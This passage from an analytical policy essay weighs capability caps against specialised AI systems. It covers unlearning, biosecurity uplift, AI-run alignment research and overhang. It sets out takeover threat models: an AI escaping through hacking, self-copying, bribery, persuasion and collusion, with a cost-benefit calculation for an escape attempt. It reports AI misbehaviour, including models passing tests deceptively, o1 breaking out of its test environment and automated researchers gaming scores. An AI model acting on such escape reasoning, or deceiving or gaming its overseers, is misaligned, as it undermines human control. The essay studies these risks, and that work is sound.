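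People can also supply the missing knowledge when they use the model. O'Brien and colleagues used the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers to create questions that non-experts would struggle to answer unaided. When each question came with its abstract, the filtered models did well, because they could still understand the text. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

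O'Brien and colleagues argue that such a model would offer limited extra help, since anyone who can find the right paper can read it themselves. This is reasonable for a single fact in one abstract, but less convincing for a task that involves hundreds of papers, because a model that can find, compare and explain them would save an amateur a lot of work.

The missing knowledge could also come from another model, since a filtered orchestrator could send its virology questions to a specialised biological model.

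### Why skills are harder to remove than facts

Filtering works best on knowledge that appears in only a few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why it can suppress precise scientific facts but does not reliably prevent tendencies such as producing abusive text. They did not test reasoning, but it would probably also be hard to filter out, because examples of inference or planning appear in many kinds of documents, including legal judgments, computer programs and detective stories.

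Some skills can be removed if examples of them are easy to identify. Lee and colleagues used unlearning to take multiplication and division out of a small model that could also add and subtract. With their best method, the model still answered 80% of the addition and subtraction problems correctly, but 1.3% of the multiplication and division problems. Distilling the resulting model again made the removal last longer. But dangerous planning is much harder to tell from useful planning than multiplication is from addition.

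Hacking skill can be hard to separate from programming skill. A developer could filter descriptions of known attacks out of the training data, but finding a new weakness in a program takes much the same understanding of code as repairing one. A model that is very good at programming might therefore work out new attacks without having read about any. If Pachocki is right that skill in cybersecurity emerges from general progress, a developer may be able to remove it only by making the model worse at programming too.

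None of these experiments tested a model that could reason well enough to work out what its developers had removed. The largest models had 6.9 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when the unfiltered one could answer about half the standard questions on hazardous biology. Removal could still be a useful alternative to a general cap in fields such as virology, where an attacker needs many specialised facts. It is much less promising for cybersecurity, where the dangerous skill is also one of the most valuable things general models do.

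## How specialisation affects the risk of losing control

An AI system with dangerous abilities can do harm if somebody misuses it. People could also lose control of it if it pursued a goal nobody intended and resisted attempts to stop it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated a roughly 5% chance that this would cause a permanent catastrophe for humanity by 2070. He raised his estimate to more than 10% the following year.

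Carlsmith suggests that developers could lower the risk by making AI systems as specialised as possible. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, make a similar case in a paper separate from the safety reports that Bengio also led. Their combined argument has four steps:

1. To take power from people and keep it, an AI system needs several different skills, long-term planning and an understanding of its own situation.
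2. A specialised system lacks at least one of these.
3. People can therefore predict, correct and contain it more easily.
4. So people are less likely to lose control of AI if they rely on specialised systems.

Both works support this with reasoning rather than experiments. Chess engines and protein models have never escaped human control, but this is weak evidence, since they only choose moves or predict protein shapes.

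### The skills an escape would take

Carlsmith worries about systems that combine three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also have what he calls strategic awareness, meaning that their plans realistically account for what they could gain from power over people.

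Bengio and colleagues sketch how such a system might proceed. It would plan carefully and acquire resources, then gain influence by hacking, bribing people or manipulating public opinion. Finally, it would disempower people, perhaps with an engineered virus. Until capable robots are common, it would depend on human industry for electricity and computer hardware, so it would probably have to persuade many people to help it.

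A system that only predicts protein structures could do almost none of this. Bengio and colleagues think such narrow systems are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape, even though they outperform people in their own fields.

However, one very strong skill might make up for several missing ones. Carlsmith points out that a specialist in hacking could copy itself to computers around the world, and that a specialist in persuasion could swing an election. He therefore defines dangerous systems by their skill at powerful tasks, whether or not the systems are general.

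Hacking and AI research are probably the most worrying specialities. A system good enough at hacking could break out of the computer it ran on and make so many copies of itself that nobody could switch them all off. It could also steal cryptocurrency and pay people to do things it couldn't do itself. A system specialised in AI research might build a broader successor, in which case its narrowness would give only temporary protection. If the specialised system matched the best human researchers, its developer could run many copies on the computers used to train it, and AI progress might become very fast.

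These cases weaken the first step of the argument but don't refute it. A system that could only hack would resemble a computer worm. It could do enormous damage but would struggle to defeat a determined human response that it did not understand. A system specialised in AI research would need a lot of computing power to train a successor, and its owner could refuse to provide it.

A government could also regulate these two specialities more strictly than the rest. That would be easier for AI research than for hacking, which is hard to separate from ordinary programming.

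### What a specialised system lacks

The second step works best for models trained only on narrow data. A model trained only on Go positions cannot have learned about its operators, the internet or money.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many valuable skills need broader training. They add that combining knowledge from many fields can produce skills that nobody trained the system to have, which makes a generalist system harder to predict.

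Bengio and colleagues suggest a way to get the benefit of broad training without putting a broad agent to work:

1. Developers build a generalist that answers questions but has no goals of its own.
2. They choose a field for a narrow system and leave out skills such as persuasion and hacking.
3. The generalist writes synthetic training data for that field.
4. The developers train the narrow system on this data and put it to work.

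They call the generalist a "Scientist AI". One part would propose cause-and-effect explanations for what people have observed, and the other would use these explanations to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. For example, a doctor might ask whether a new drug will lower blood pressure and get a probability of 70%.

In their view, an AI system is dangerous in this way only if it has intelligence, goals and a wide enough range of possible actions. The Scientist AI would be very intelligent but have no goals, and it could only answer questions. The narrow system might have a goal and the means to act on it, but would know too little to escape by itself.

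This was only a research plan, and it depends on synthetic data being good enough. The radiology tool that Mansuri and colleagues built gained nothing from training on synthetic reports. The parity experiments by Michaud and colleagues suggest that a narrow system may also need to learn many prerequisites first. If the data had to cover all the prerequisites for legal reasoning, the "narrow" system might become fairly general.

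The generalist could also become dangerous. Bengio and colleagues note that a user could keep asking it what an agent would do next to reach some goal, and have a simple program carry out each answer. They propose using a second copy of the Scientist AI to estimate the risk of harm from each question and answer, and to block any above a set level. A strict cap on general capability might forbid the generalist even with this safeguard, although its purpose is to make safer specialists.

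### Specialists that keep their breadth

Specialists derived from a general model fit the second step much less well, because they may keep most of that model's knowledge. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper on policing that has not yet been peer reviewed, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that any classification must follow "the model, not the wrapper". A police tool that only summarises witness statements would still count as general-purpose if it ran on a general language model.

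The same rule seems right for loss of control. The tool's model may contain a good deal of knowledge about hacking, which matters if someone later connects the tool to the internet and gives it a longer task. Unlearning would not reliably remove this risk, because Lee and colleagues found that hidden abilities can return after a little training.

Fine-tuning may even make a general model less safe, since training on one task can change how the model behaves on others. Harmless training disabled one of the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tested. Relins and Birks warn that fine-tuning can also change a model's biases in ways that tests of the earlier version would not predict.

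Tuning that changed the model's general tendencies would be more serious. Suppose a company tuned a sales assistant on conversations in which misleading the customer led to a sale. The assistant might learn only a sales technique, or it might become more willing to mislead people in general, including the staff who supervise it. A test that covered only sales could not show which had happened.

A developer can partly deal with this by repeating the general model's safety tests after each round of tuning, including tests unrelated to the product. But a company that has to test its specialised model on everything loses one of the main advantages of specialisation.

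### Whether tools stay tools

The second step also assumes that developers will be content with systems that do not plan or act for themselves. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called such systems "tool AI" in the early 2010s. His main example was Google Maps, which compares routes and displays the best one, then leaves the driver to decide. An agent would calculate the best action in the same way but then carry it out.

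The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this arrangement would not last, partly because people slow the work down. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a job takes, speeding up everything else can make the job at most 1/h times faster. Suppose an AI system works for nine minutes and a person then checks the result for one minute. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the job takes 1.9 minutes. Removing the person would then save 53% of the time, up from 10% before.

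A person working with a specialised AI may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. Human players once contributed a lot by choosing among the programs' suggestions, but by around 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as simple as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that agents learn better than tools. A medical trial that can stop once the results are clear may need far fewer patients than one of fixed size. Similarly, an AI system that chooses which data to study or how long to think can learn more from the same resources. An agent can also do anything a tool can, because it can choose not to act.

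*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might itself recommend being turned into an agent. If someone asks for the best plan to reach a goal, the plan should make good use of everything that person controls, including the AI system, so the best plan may be to let the system do the work. This could happen with a broad adviser but not with a route planner, which can only recommend roads.

Training may push in the same direction. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, claims that AI systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, citing OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. Both o1 and the other OpenAI model it mentions are general, so these cases are weak evidence of whether a narrow system would take similar initiative.

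These objections make it unrealistic to expect that most AI will only give advice. But they concern autonomy, while the safety argument for specialisation relies mainly on systems being narrow. Several of Gwern's examples, such as trading programs and chess engines, are narrow systems that can act without human approval. Many of the useful "actions" he lists, such as choosing which part of an image to examine, take place inside the system and don't require access to a bank account or the internet.

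The main difficulty is that autonomy can create demand for broad capabilities. A driverless car can stay narrow because its job is always driving, but an agent that runs a project for months will meet unforeseen problems. Carlsmith adds that some jobs, such as designing a good railway system, may offer too few examples for direct training. The easiest solution could be a general agent that learns new tasks quickly.

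Gwern accepts that regulation could slow or stop the adoption of agents, although he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. Aguirre's liability rule might help because, unlike a plain compute limit, it distinguishes tools from agents.

### Prediction, correction and containment

Suppose a specialised system had a goal that conflicted with what people wanted. Carlsmith argues that a less capable system would still have good reasons to cooperate, because it would find it harder to gain, keep or use power.

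A simple calculation illustrates this. Let p be the chance that an attempt to escape succeeds, G what the system would gain by its own standards and C what it would lose if it failed. The attempt is worthwhile on average only if

p × G > (1 − p) × C, or p > C/(G + C)

Suppose an AI system would gain nine times as much from a successful escape as it would lose from a failed one. An attempt would then be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 10%. If the escape had four stages and the system had a 70% chance at each, its overall chance would be about 24%, so the attempt would be worthwhile. If one stage required persuasion and the system had only a 10% chance at it, its overall chance would fall to about 3%, and it would do better to cooperate.

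The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the four stages are independent and that the system cannot get around the stage it is bad at. The calculation also applies only to a system that understands its situation well enough to weigh the choice. A system without that understanding would not pose this kind of threat, though it could still cause accidents.

Developers can also limit how far ahead a system plans. Carlsmith notes that a system with only short-term goals has less reason to deceive people now to gain power later. He doubts this can be a complete solution, because companies will want AI for long projects too.

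Narrow systems are also easier to correct. A facial recognition tool gives a police officer a match score, which the officer can weigh against other evidence. A general model may instead write the whole analysis. Relins and Birks point out that the officer can then find its mistakes only by repeating much of the work, which removes the reason for using the model.

The most important objection to this step is that several narrow agents could work together. Bengio and colleagues argue that if two AI systems could each better achieve their goals by cooperating at people's expense, it would be rational for them to cooperate even if nobody had programmed them to. One might be good at hacking and the other at persuasion. Collusion would be especially likely between copies of the same system, because they would have the same goals. Specialists tuned from one general model might also tend to collude,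 since they would share most of their training.

To collude, AI agents would have to communicate, recognise that they had compatible aims and trust each other enough to take a risk. Truly narrow systems might be unable to do any of these things. An owner can also control which systems exchange messages, and buy systems from different developers so that they have less in common.

Testing for collusion would still be difficult. Good behaviour from each system alone would not prove that a group was safe, so the company would also have to test combinations. With 30 specialised systems, there are 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible groups of three, too many to study each one closely.

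### Specifying and certifying a bounded task

Engineers have a separate reason to prefer specialised systems, because they can define what a bounded task requires and check whether a system meets the requirement. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short digital fingerprint. It does only one thing, so experts have been able to study it thoroughly for many years, and software developers rely on it almost everywhere.

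A clear specification also lets engineers give each component only the access it needs. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that a model should normally have no access to the internet, files, webcam or keyboard while it answers questions. This limits the damage if the model malfunctions or somebody hacks it. The rest of the system must still check the model's output, because even a language model that can only write text could spread a harmful program if another component emailed that text automatically.

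For some ordinary software, engineers can prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. They can rarely do this for learned models. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning is poorly suited to such specifications, and that tasks such as translation and content recommendation are extremely hard to specify. A full specification might be too long to write, or people might disagree about what it should contain.

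A narrow learned model is easier to test than a general one, but usually not much easier to prove safe. If a system passes n tests with no failures, its developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. About 30,000 tests with no failures would show, with the same confidence, that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses.

Testing works only if the tests resemble real use. A hospital can collect typical scans to test a scan reader, but nobody can collect a representative sample of everything people might ask a chatbot. Relins and Birks also emphasise that most general models produce open-ended text, which often has no agreed standard of success.

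Testing has limits even for narrow systems. Bengio and colleagues note that aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers also have to rely on understanding the design, and they understand the inside of a large neural network much less well than they understand an aircraft wing.

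The bigger advantage for control is that a narrow system is less likely to deceive its testers. Carlsmith warns that a strategically aware system with bad goals might behave well during a test so that people would start using it. A weather model cannot detect that it is being tested, so its results are much easier to trust.

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to that year's *International AI Safety Report*, Dobbe (2025) objects to certifying any model in isolation. He argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its users and the organisation around it. An accurate facial recognition model can be dangerous in the hands of a government that persecutes a minority. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but aviation copes because pilots get new measurements and train for sudden changes. So a certificate for a narrow model would not guarantee that people used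 it safely.

Dobbe nonetheless favours simpler models in many safety-critical settings, because engineers can design the rest of the system around them. He thinks software is especially prone to what he calls the "curse of flexibility". Because physical materials don't constrain software, developers keep adding functions and patches until nobody fully understands what the program should do. He sees general-purpose AI as the extreme case.

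Relins and Birks turn this preference into a rule. A public service should build a narrow tool if one can solve the problem and the service has the data, methods and expertise to build it. Otherwise, the service should record why it needs a general model. They admit that a narrow tool will not be viable in many cases.

They also point out that the difficulty of building narrow tools improves safety by keeping their number low enough for inspectors to keep up. This doesn't guarantee safety, since narrow policing tools for recognising faces and predicting reoffending have had serious problems with bias. But researchers could measure these problems because each tool did one defined job.

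None of these works measures whether certification prevents loss of control. El-Mhamdi and colleagues review research from several fields, Dobbe relies on safety engineers' long experience with software, and Relins and Birks cite studies of bias and error. They provide fairly strong evidence that people can test bounded systems more thoroughly, but the claim that this would stop an AI system from seizing power is an inference, though a reasonable one.

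### How much of the argument survives

The answer depends on how developers make a system specialised.

| Kind of system | What still protects people | Main weakness | How much of the argument survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on narrow data | It lacks most of the skills and knowledge an escape would take | Specialists in hacking or AI research | Most of it |
| Derived specialist | Limits on its access and actions | The general model's knowledge remains, and tuning may change its behaviour | Little, unless developers have removed dangerous abilities in a lasting way |
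| Combined system | People can watch and cut the links between components | The whole may have every skill that its parts lack | Some of it, if people control the links |

The argument that specialisation lowers the risk of losing control is convincing for systems trained only on narrow data, except in a few dangerous fields. A medical imaging system could become far better than any doctor at reading scans without getting closer to being able to take power.

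A specialised system derived from a general model is better understood as a general model with a restricted job. Limiting its access is useful, but a company could apply the same limits to the original model, so calling the system "specialised" adds almost no protection.

The risk from combined systems depends on how the components are connected and controlled. If engineers keep each component narrow, restrict its access and record the messages between components, the whole system may be easier to supervise than one large agent. However, if the orchestrator plans for the long term and can use hacking and persuasion tools, the system is not necessarily safe just because each tool is narrow.

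Carlsmith thinks that any safety strategy based on limiting capability may become obsolete, because developers have strong incentives to keep building more capable systems. A government-enforced cap could restrain those incentives. But most of the new specialised systems it encouraged would probably be derived from general models, and the argument that specialisation reduces risk is weak for such systems. Most of the protection against losing control would therefore have to come from the cap's limit on the capability of the general models themselves.

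## Misuse, defence and oversight when general capability is restricted

A cap on general AI would affect criminals, software engineers, vaccine researchers and governments, whatever the AI systems' own aims. Some of these effects would make people safer, but others would remove useful defences or give a few organisations more power.

### Specialised tools in the wrong hands

Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that the first large-scale harm from AI may come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre elsewhere. For example, an expert who wanted to make a biological weapon would need only a model with strong biological skills. The article also accepts that some risks, including loss of control, depend on general AI.

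Two of its examples of present harm only weakly support its title: the collapse in work for translators, and the extreme flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which may have contributed to several suicides. Both involve general models, so they do not show that a narrow system would have done the same damage.

In 2022, researchers took a narrow AI tool meant to make molecules less toxic and used it to design more toxic ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this took only trivial changes. The tool's narrowness did not prevent this, although the tool produced only designs, and someone would still have had to make the molecules.

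The number of specialised tools has increased greatly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a count of 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Of the 57 leading tools researchers assessed in detail, 82.5% had at least one open-source component.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that 23% of the leading tools had high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. If these figures refer to the same 57 tools, as they probably do, about 13 were risky and anyone could download 8 of them. The rating took accessibility into account, so it is unsurprising that many of the risky tools were open. A separate survey found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

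A cap on general capability would not restrict most of these tools, because they are probably far too small to reach the compute limits now under discussion. If a cap also pushed developers towards specialised work, they would build more such tools. The cap could therefore slightly increase this risk unless a government regulated dangerous tools separately.

The best reason to worry less about specialised tools is that designing a weapon is only a small part of making one. AI-generated proteins often do not work, so people have to make and test them. Researchers recently used a biological model to generate a heavily modified virus, but it infects only bacteria. An attacker would also need equipment, controlled materials and laboratory skill. Specialised tools mostly help the few people who already have all of these.

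### What a general assistant gives a novice

General assistants could increase the number of people able to carry out an attack. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. But a model that answers such questions well may not be able to guide a beginner through weeks of practical work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether access to AI models helps novices do laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, five tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with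 the safety classifiers switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Because so few people finished, the results are compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters.

The partial results favoured AI somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

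The models were least useful for a task that involved analysing genetic sequences, where they often gave wrong answers. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

This is the best public evidence, but the models tested are more than a year old, and current models would probably help more. However, the trial gave beginners a laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain secretly.

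A cap that limited general models to roughly the ability of the models used in the trial would probably keep their help to beginners fairly modest, which counts in its favour. A cap at today's level would do less, because it would leave stronger models in use.

General and specialised systems can also be more dangerous together than separately. AI agents can now operate specialised biological tools for people who could not use them on their own, though there is little research on how much this adds to the risk. The experiments with small orchestrators suggest that a modest general model may be enough to operate these tools, so a cap would have to be very low to prevent it. Governments could more easily restrict access to the riskiest tools.

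### Finding software flaws first

An AI system that finds software flaws can help criminals exploit them or help owners fix them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI has so far mainly made existing kinds of attack faster and larger, and that its effect on the number of attacks is unknown.

Defenders have a lot to gain from AI. Several companies have announced AI agents that look for and repair flaws, and some researchers hope AI could rewrite large amounts of old code to make it more secure. The report warns that overly broad restrictions could slow the spread of these defences and weaken national security.

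A capability cap might help defenders if everyone obeyed it. Each new model can find flaws that earlier models missed, so defenders have to start searching again. Under a cap, they could work through the flaws that the best legal model can find. Suppose a large program has 1,000 such flaws and its owner fixes 10% of the remaining ones each month. After two years, about 80 would be left. This example is simplified, since programmers keep adding new code with new flaws.

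The cap's effect would be much worse if a hostile state ignored it. That state's hackers could use a stronger model to find flaws that nobody else's tools could detect, and companies that obeyed the cap would have given up their best defence.

Specialised defensive tools could fill part of the gap. Hospitals, power companies and other critical services are slow to adopt AI security tools, partly because there is no standard way to check the tools' quality. Attackers are not held back by this. A tool that only checked code in one programming language for known types of flaw would be easier to test and approve, but it would probably miss an attack that combined a programming error with a misconfigured network and a careless employee. A tool that could find such combinations would need much of the breadth of a general model, and attackers would want it too.

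### Vaccines and other medical defences

An article in the online magazine Persuasion makes a similar argument about disease in response to calls for a ban on superintelligence. It says that people could use AI to design deadly viruses, but argues that the same AI might quickly produce vaccines against them, or even one vaccine against them all. Banning the AI could therefore remove the defence along with the threat.

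This is a stronger objection to banning biological AI than to capping general AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, notes that specialised biological tools already contribute to vaccine development and cancer treatment. A cap that left these tools unrestricted would preserve much of this defence.

General models would still help with the rest of the work, such as reading thousands of papers, planning trials and organising production. During an outbreak, saving even a few weeks on these jobs could matter a lot. A capped model could do some of this work, so the loss from a cap would depend on how much better an uncapped model would be.

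### Safety research with general models

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, is harder to do with narrow tools. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave much of this work to Claude Opus 4.8, a general model from Anthropic. They asked it to correct ten faults in smaller models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

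Copies of Claude first surveyed the research. Five copies then worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy repeatedly proposed a method, wrote a short paper on it and trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result and rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

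For all ten faults, the top-scoring methods also improved the models on a test the automated researchers had never seen. Chen and colleagues then applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and those models improved too.

They also asked 28 experienced people for ideas on seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour, so five of them working for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the chips used for training. The human researchers received $150 an hour, so eight hours on one idea would cost $1,200.

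Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the human researchers, who could not test and improve their ideas, while the automated result was the best of about 150 attempts. Even so, the result suggests that general models can do useful safety research quickly and cheaply. A specialised replacement would have to read papers, write code, design experiments and explain its methods, so it would hardly be narrow.

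A cap at today's level would leave this research legal, because the models already exist. The research might also remain useful as a government raised the cap, since a legal model could help researchers correct a somewhat stronger one. In another experiment, the slightly weaker Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data to correct an early version of Opus 4.8. The corrected model scored 65% on an audit covering the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

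*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the main reason not to rely on automated alignment research. Much of this research involves vague questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Automated researchers might make systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then release a dangerous model while believing it was safe, even if none of the automated researchers had tried to deceive anyone.

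Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing faults that researchers can already measure. They still caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly cases in which the automated researcher resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. A strict cap would therefore clearly slow work on well-understood faults. How much it would slow the hardest safety research is much less certain, because nobody yet knows how far to trust a general model's work there.

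### Inspecting many tools

If AI development depends on a few large general models, inspectors can examine each one. The largest developers already test new models for dangerous biological skills before release, but these tests do not always give a clear answer. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level, and OpenAI took similar precautions with GPT-5.

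A specialised tool is simpler to inspect, but inspecting many of them can take much more work overall. Suppose an inspector works 46 weeks a year and needs four weeks to check one biological tool. Checking all 1,107 tools would take one inspector about 96 years. Checking only the 57 leading ones would take about five years, and checking the 13 or so with high potential for misuse would take just over one.

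Inspectors would therefore have to choose which tools to examine and could easily miss a dangerous one that nobody had heard of. The tools also come from 76 countries, most of which have no power over developers in the others. Relins and Birks hoped that narrow tools would be hard enough to build to keep their number manageable. That may be true of police software, but it does not seem true of biological tools.

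*From Turing to Tomorrow* describes several ways a government could respond. The government could require risk assessments and safeguards for the most dangerous tools and let only qualified researchers use them. It could instead start by reviewing the published evidence and agreeing voluntary guidelines with companies. It could also prepare society for widespread access to such tools, for example by improving outbreak detection. Preparation is especially important for open-source tools, because no government can recall every copy.

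Derived specialists would be easier to oversee than this suggests, because many of them share the same general model. An inspector could examine that model thoroughly and then run shorter tests on each tuned version. The shorter tests would still be needed because tuning can change a model's behaviour or weaken its safeguards.

Inspectors would also need to test combinations of tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that tests usually examine one tool at a time, although a real project may use several. A cap could therefore make general models easier to supervise but give inspectors more work overall.

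### Who may go above the cap

A government might want to let some people use AI above the cap, for example to test defences or do safety research. In a 2026 essay on slowing AI development, Carlsmith names concentration of power as his main worry about such restrictions. He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

He is less concerned about ordinary regulation within one country. The US Federal Aviation Administration decides which aircraft may fly but doesn't build or own any, and an AI regulator could work the same way. Several companies could keep competing without having to show each other their methods.

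International rules are harder because rival countries have no neutral regulator they all trust. To approve a new American model, inspectors might need to see how it works. The US government would probably assume that Chinese inspectors would pass the details to their government, and China would have the same fear about American inspectors. Countries might avoid the problem by putting all advanced AI into one shared project, or by letting the strongest country enforce the rules, but either choice would give a small group enormous power.

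Exemptions would make this worse if everyone else had only weaker systems. An intelligence agency with an exempt model might find flaws in foreign computers that no legal tool could find or repair. Its advantage would grow the further its model was above the cap. Specialised tools would protect other countries only in fields where the tools could match the exempt model.

Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring transparency and setting expiry dates for special powers. These measures would help, although governments do not always give up emergency powers on time. Carlsmith also points out that unrestricted AI development could concentrate power in a few companies or governments. It is therefore unclear whether a cap would increase or reduce the concentration of power overall, and the effect would depend heavily on who received exemptions.

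### If a state or company breaks the cap

A country would be tempted to break the cap if it expected its rival to do so. Carlsmith illustrates this with an invented example in which a country puts the chance of human extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both wait. The country has reason to rush if its rival is rushing, but if the rival is waiting, rushing would raise the risk by 40 percentage points.

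In this example, both countries will want to obey the cap as long as each trusts the other to do the same. That is more hopeful than the usual arms race, in which each side always gains by building more weapons. But a government that did not believe in the risk of extinction might break the cap whatever its rivals did.

A secret project would have less computing power than the leading companies had before the cap, but better methods could gradually make up for that. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a project with a share s of the leader's compute reaches the leader's old level after

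8 × log₂(1/s) months.

The eight-month figure is the central estimate of the 2024 study led by Anson Ho, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The table also shows the result if the compute needed falls tenfold each year, the top of the planning range suggested earlier.

| Share of the leader's compute | Time to catch up if the need halves every eight months | Time to catch up if the need falls tenfold a year |
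|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 years | 1 year |
| 1% | 4.4 years | 2 years |
| 0.1% | 6.6 years | 3 years |

These figures don't account for progress by the leader. Legal developers under a fixed compute cap could also use better methods, so the secret project would have to exceed the cap to overtake them. Carlsmith expects progress in methods to slow during a pause, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments. However, AI systems that do research could speed progress up again.

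He thinks a large group of countries could control AI chips well enough to prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but he is much less confident about decades. A small team looking for better training methods is easier to hide than a data centre, and a government would need very intrusive surveillance to find every such team. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite the international ban, partly because the treaty had no effective means of verification.

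Democracies could also lose ground to authoritarian states if they restricted their own companies and those states did not. The danger would be greatest if the specialised systems that remained legal were much weaker than general ones for military planning or intelligence work. The leading country could lose its advantage even under an agreement that every country obeyed, since the others would have time to catch up.

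### When the cap ends

If a government lifted the cap after several years, developers might suddenly build much more capable general systems. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* calls this potential for a rapid increase in capabilities an overhang. Researchers can measure it by how much more training compute leading companies could use.

The size of the jump would depend on what the cap had limited. Suppose a cap lasts three years, and that each year developers can afford twice as much compute and better methods make each unit of compute three times as effective. Without a cap, effective compute would grow 6-fold each year and 216-fold over the three years.

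| Type of cap | What developers could add when it ended | Equivalent amount of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on training compute | 8 times the compute | 1.2 years |
| Fixed limit on measured capability | 8 times the compute, with methods 27 times as efficient | 3 years |

The growth rates are invented. The fixed compute limit produces a smaller jump when it ends because developers have already been using the better methods. A capability limit prevents them from doing so, so it holds capability down more while it lasts but leads to a larger jump afterwards. The figure in the second row may be too high, since developers might discover fewer good methods if they could not test them in stronger models.

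Holden Karnofsky warns in *We're not ready* that if a temporary ban covered only large training runs, companies could keep improving their chips, algorithms and post-training. Ending the ban might then bring extraordinarily fast progress and a more intense international race. Specialised work could add to the jump, because the data companies had created to train legal, medical and programming specialist models would be very useful for training the first general model after the cap.

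Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for similar jumps elsewhere and found none. This is a reason not to assume that developers would catch up completely, though few technologies have had a legal limit on their scale while their main inputs kept improving. *Cruxes for overhang* suggests that after a pause, progress would be faster than the old rate but not fast enough to catch up in full.

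A government could reduce the jump by raising the cap in steps. Carlsmith prefers this to a single pause, because developers would have to meet safety standards before each new stage. Gradual increases would also give makers of specialised tools some warning that stronger general systems were coming.

### The benefits people would give up

Supporters of caps often argue that AI can provide most of its benefits without becoming much more general. This is plausible for protein design, weather forecasting and medical imaging, which a cap on general models would barely affect. People could also find many new uses for existing general models.

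The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, has developed this idea in a scenario called the Tool AI Pathway, which Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote after interviewing experts. They describe a future in which powerful AI helps people but has little ability to act independently, and they ask whether such tools could deliver many of the benefits expected from AGI.

Nearly all the experts interviewed for the project preferred this future, at least in the near term. The group included Aguirre, who proposes caps, so it does not represent AI researchers as a whole. A co-author later explained that people mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution and might have reacted differently to a permanent one. The scenario helps show what such a future would require, but it is not evidence that the tools would be as productive as general systems.

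The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British policymakers five possible futures. They are not predictions, and none includes new action by the UK government. In two of them, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progress slows after 2028. The causes include shortages of chips and data, disrupted supply chains and the limits of current methods, but not a legal cap.

AI stays general in both of these futures. General systems can perform well-defined tasks about as well as a competent human assistant, and they write nearly all computer code. They also help discover drugs and materials, although they rarely produce new ideas. The Government Office for Science assumes that slower progress would leave people with weaker general systems, which fits the earlier evidence that limiting how well systems perform does not make them narrow.

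In the Slow Burn future, defences against cyberattacks generally keep up, and the economy gains very little. In the Open Frontier future, many people can obtain AI close to the best available, the economy gains more, and misuse often outpaces defence. Since capability is about the same in both, this large difference in safety comes mostly from who has access to AI and how widely they use it, and a cap on capability alone would not determine either.

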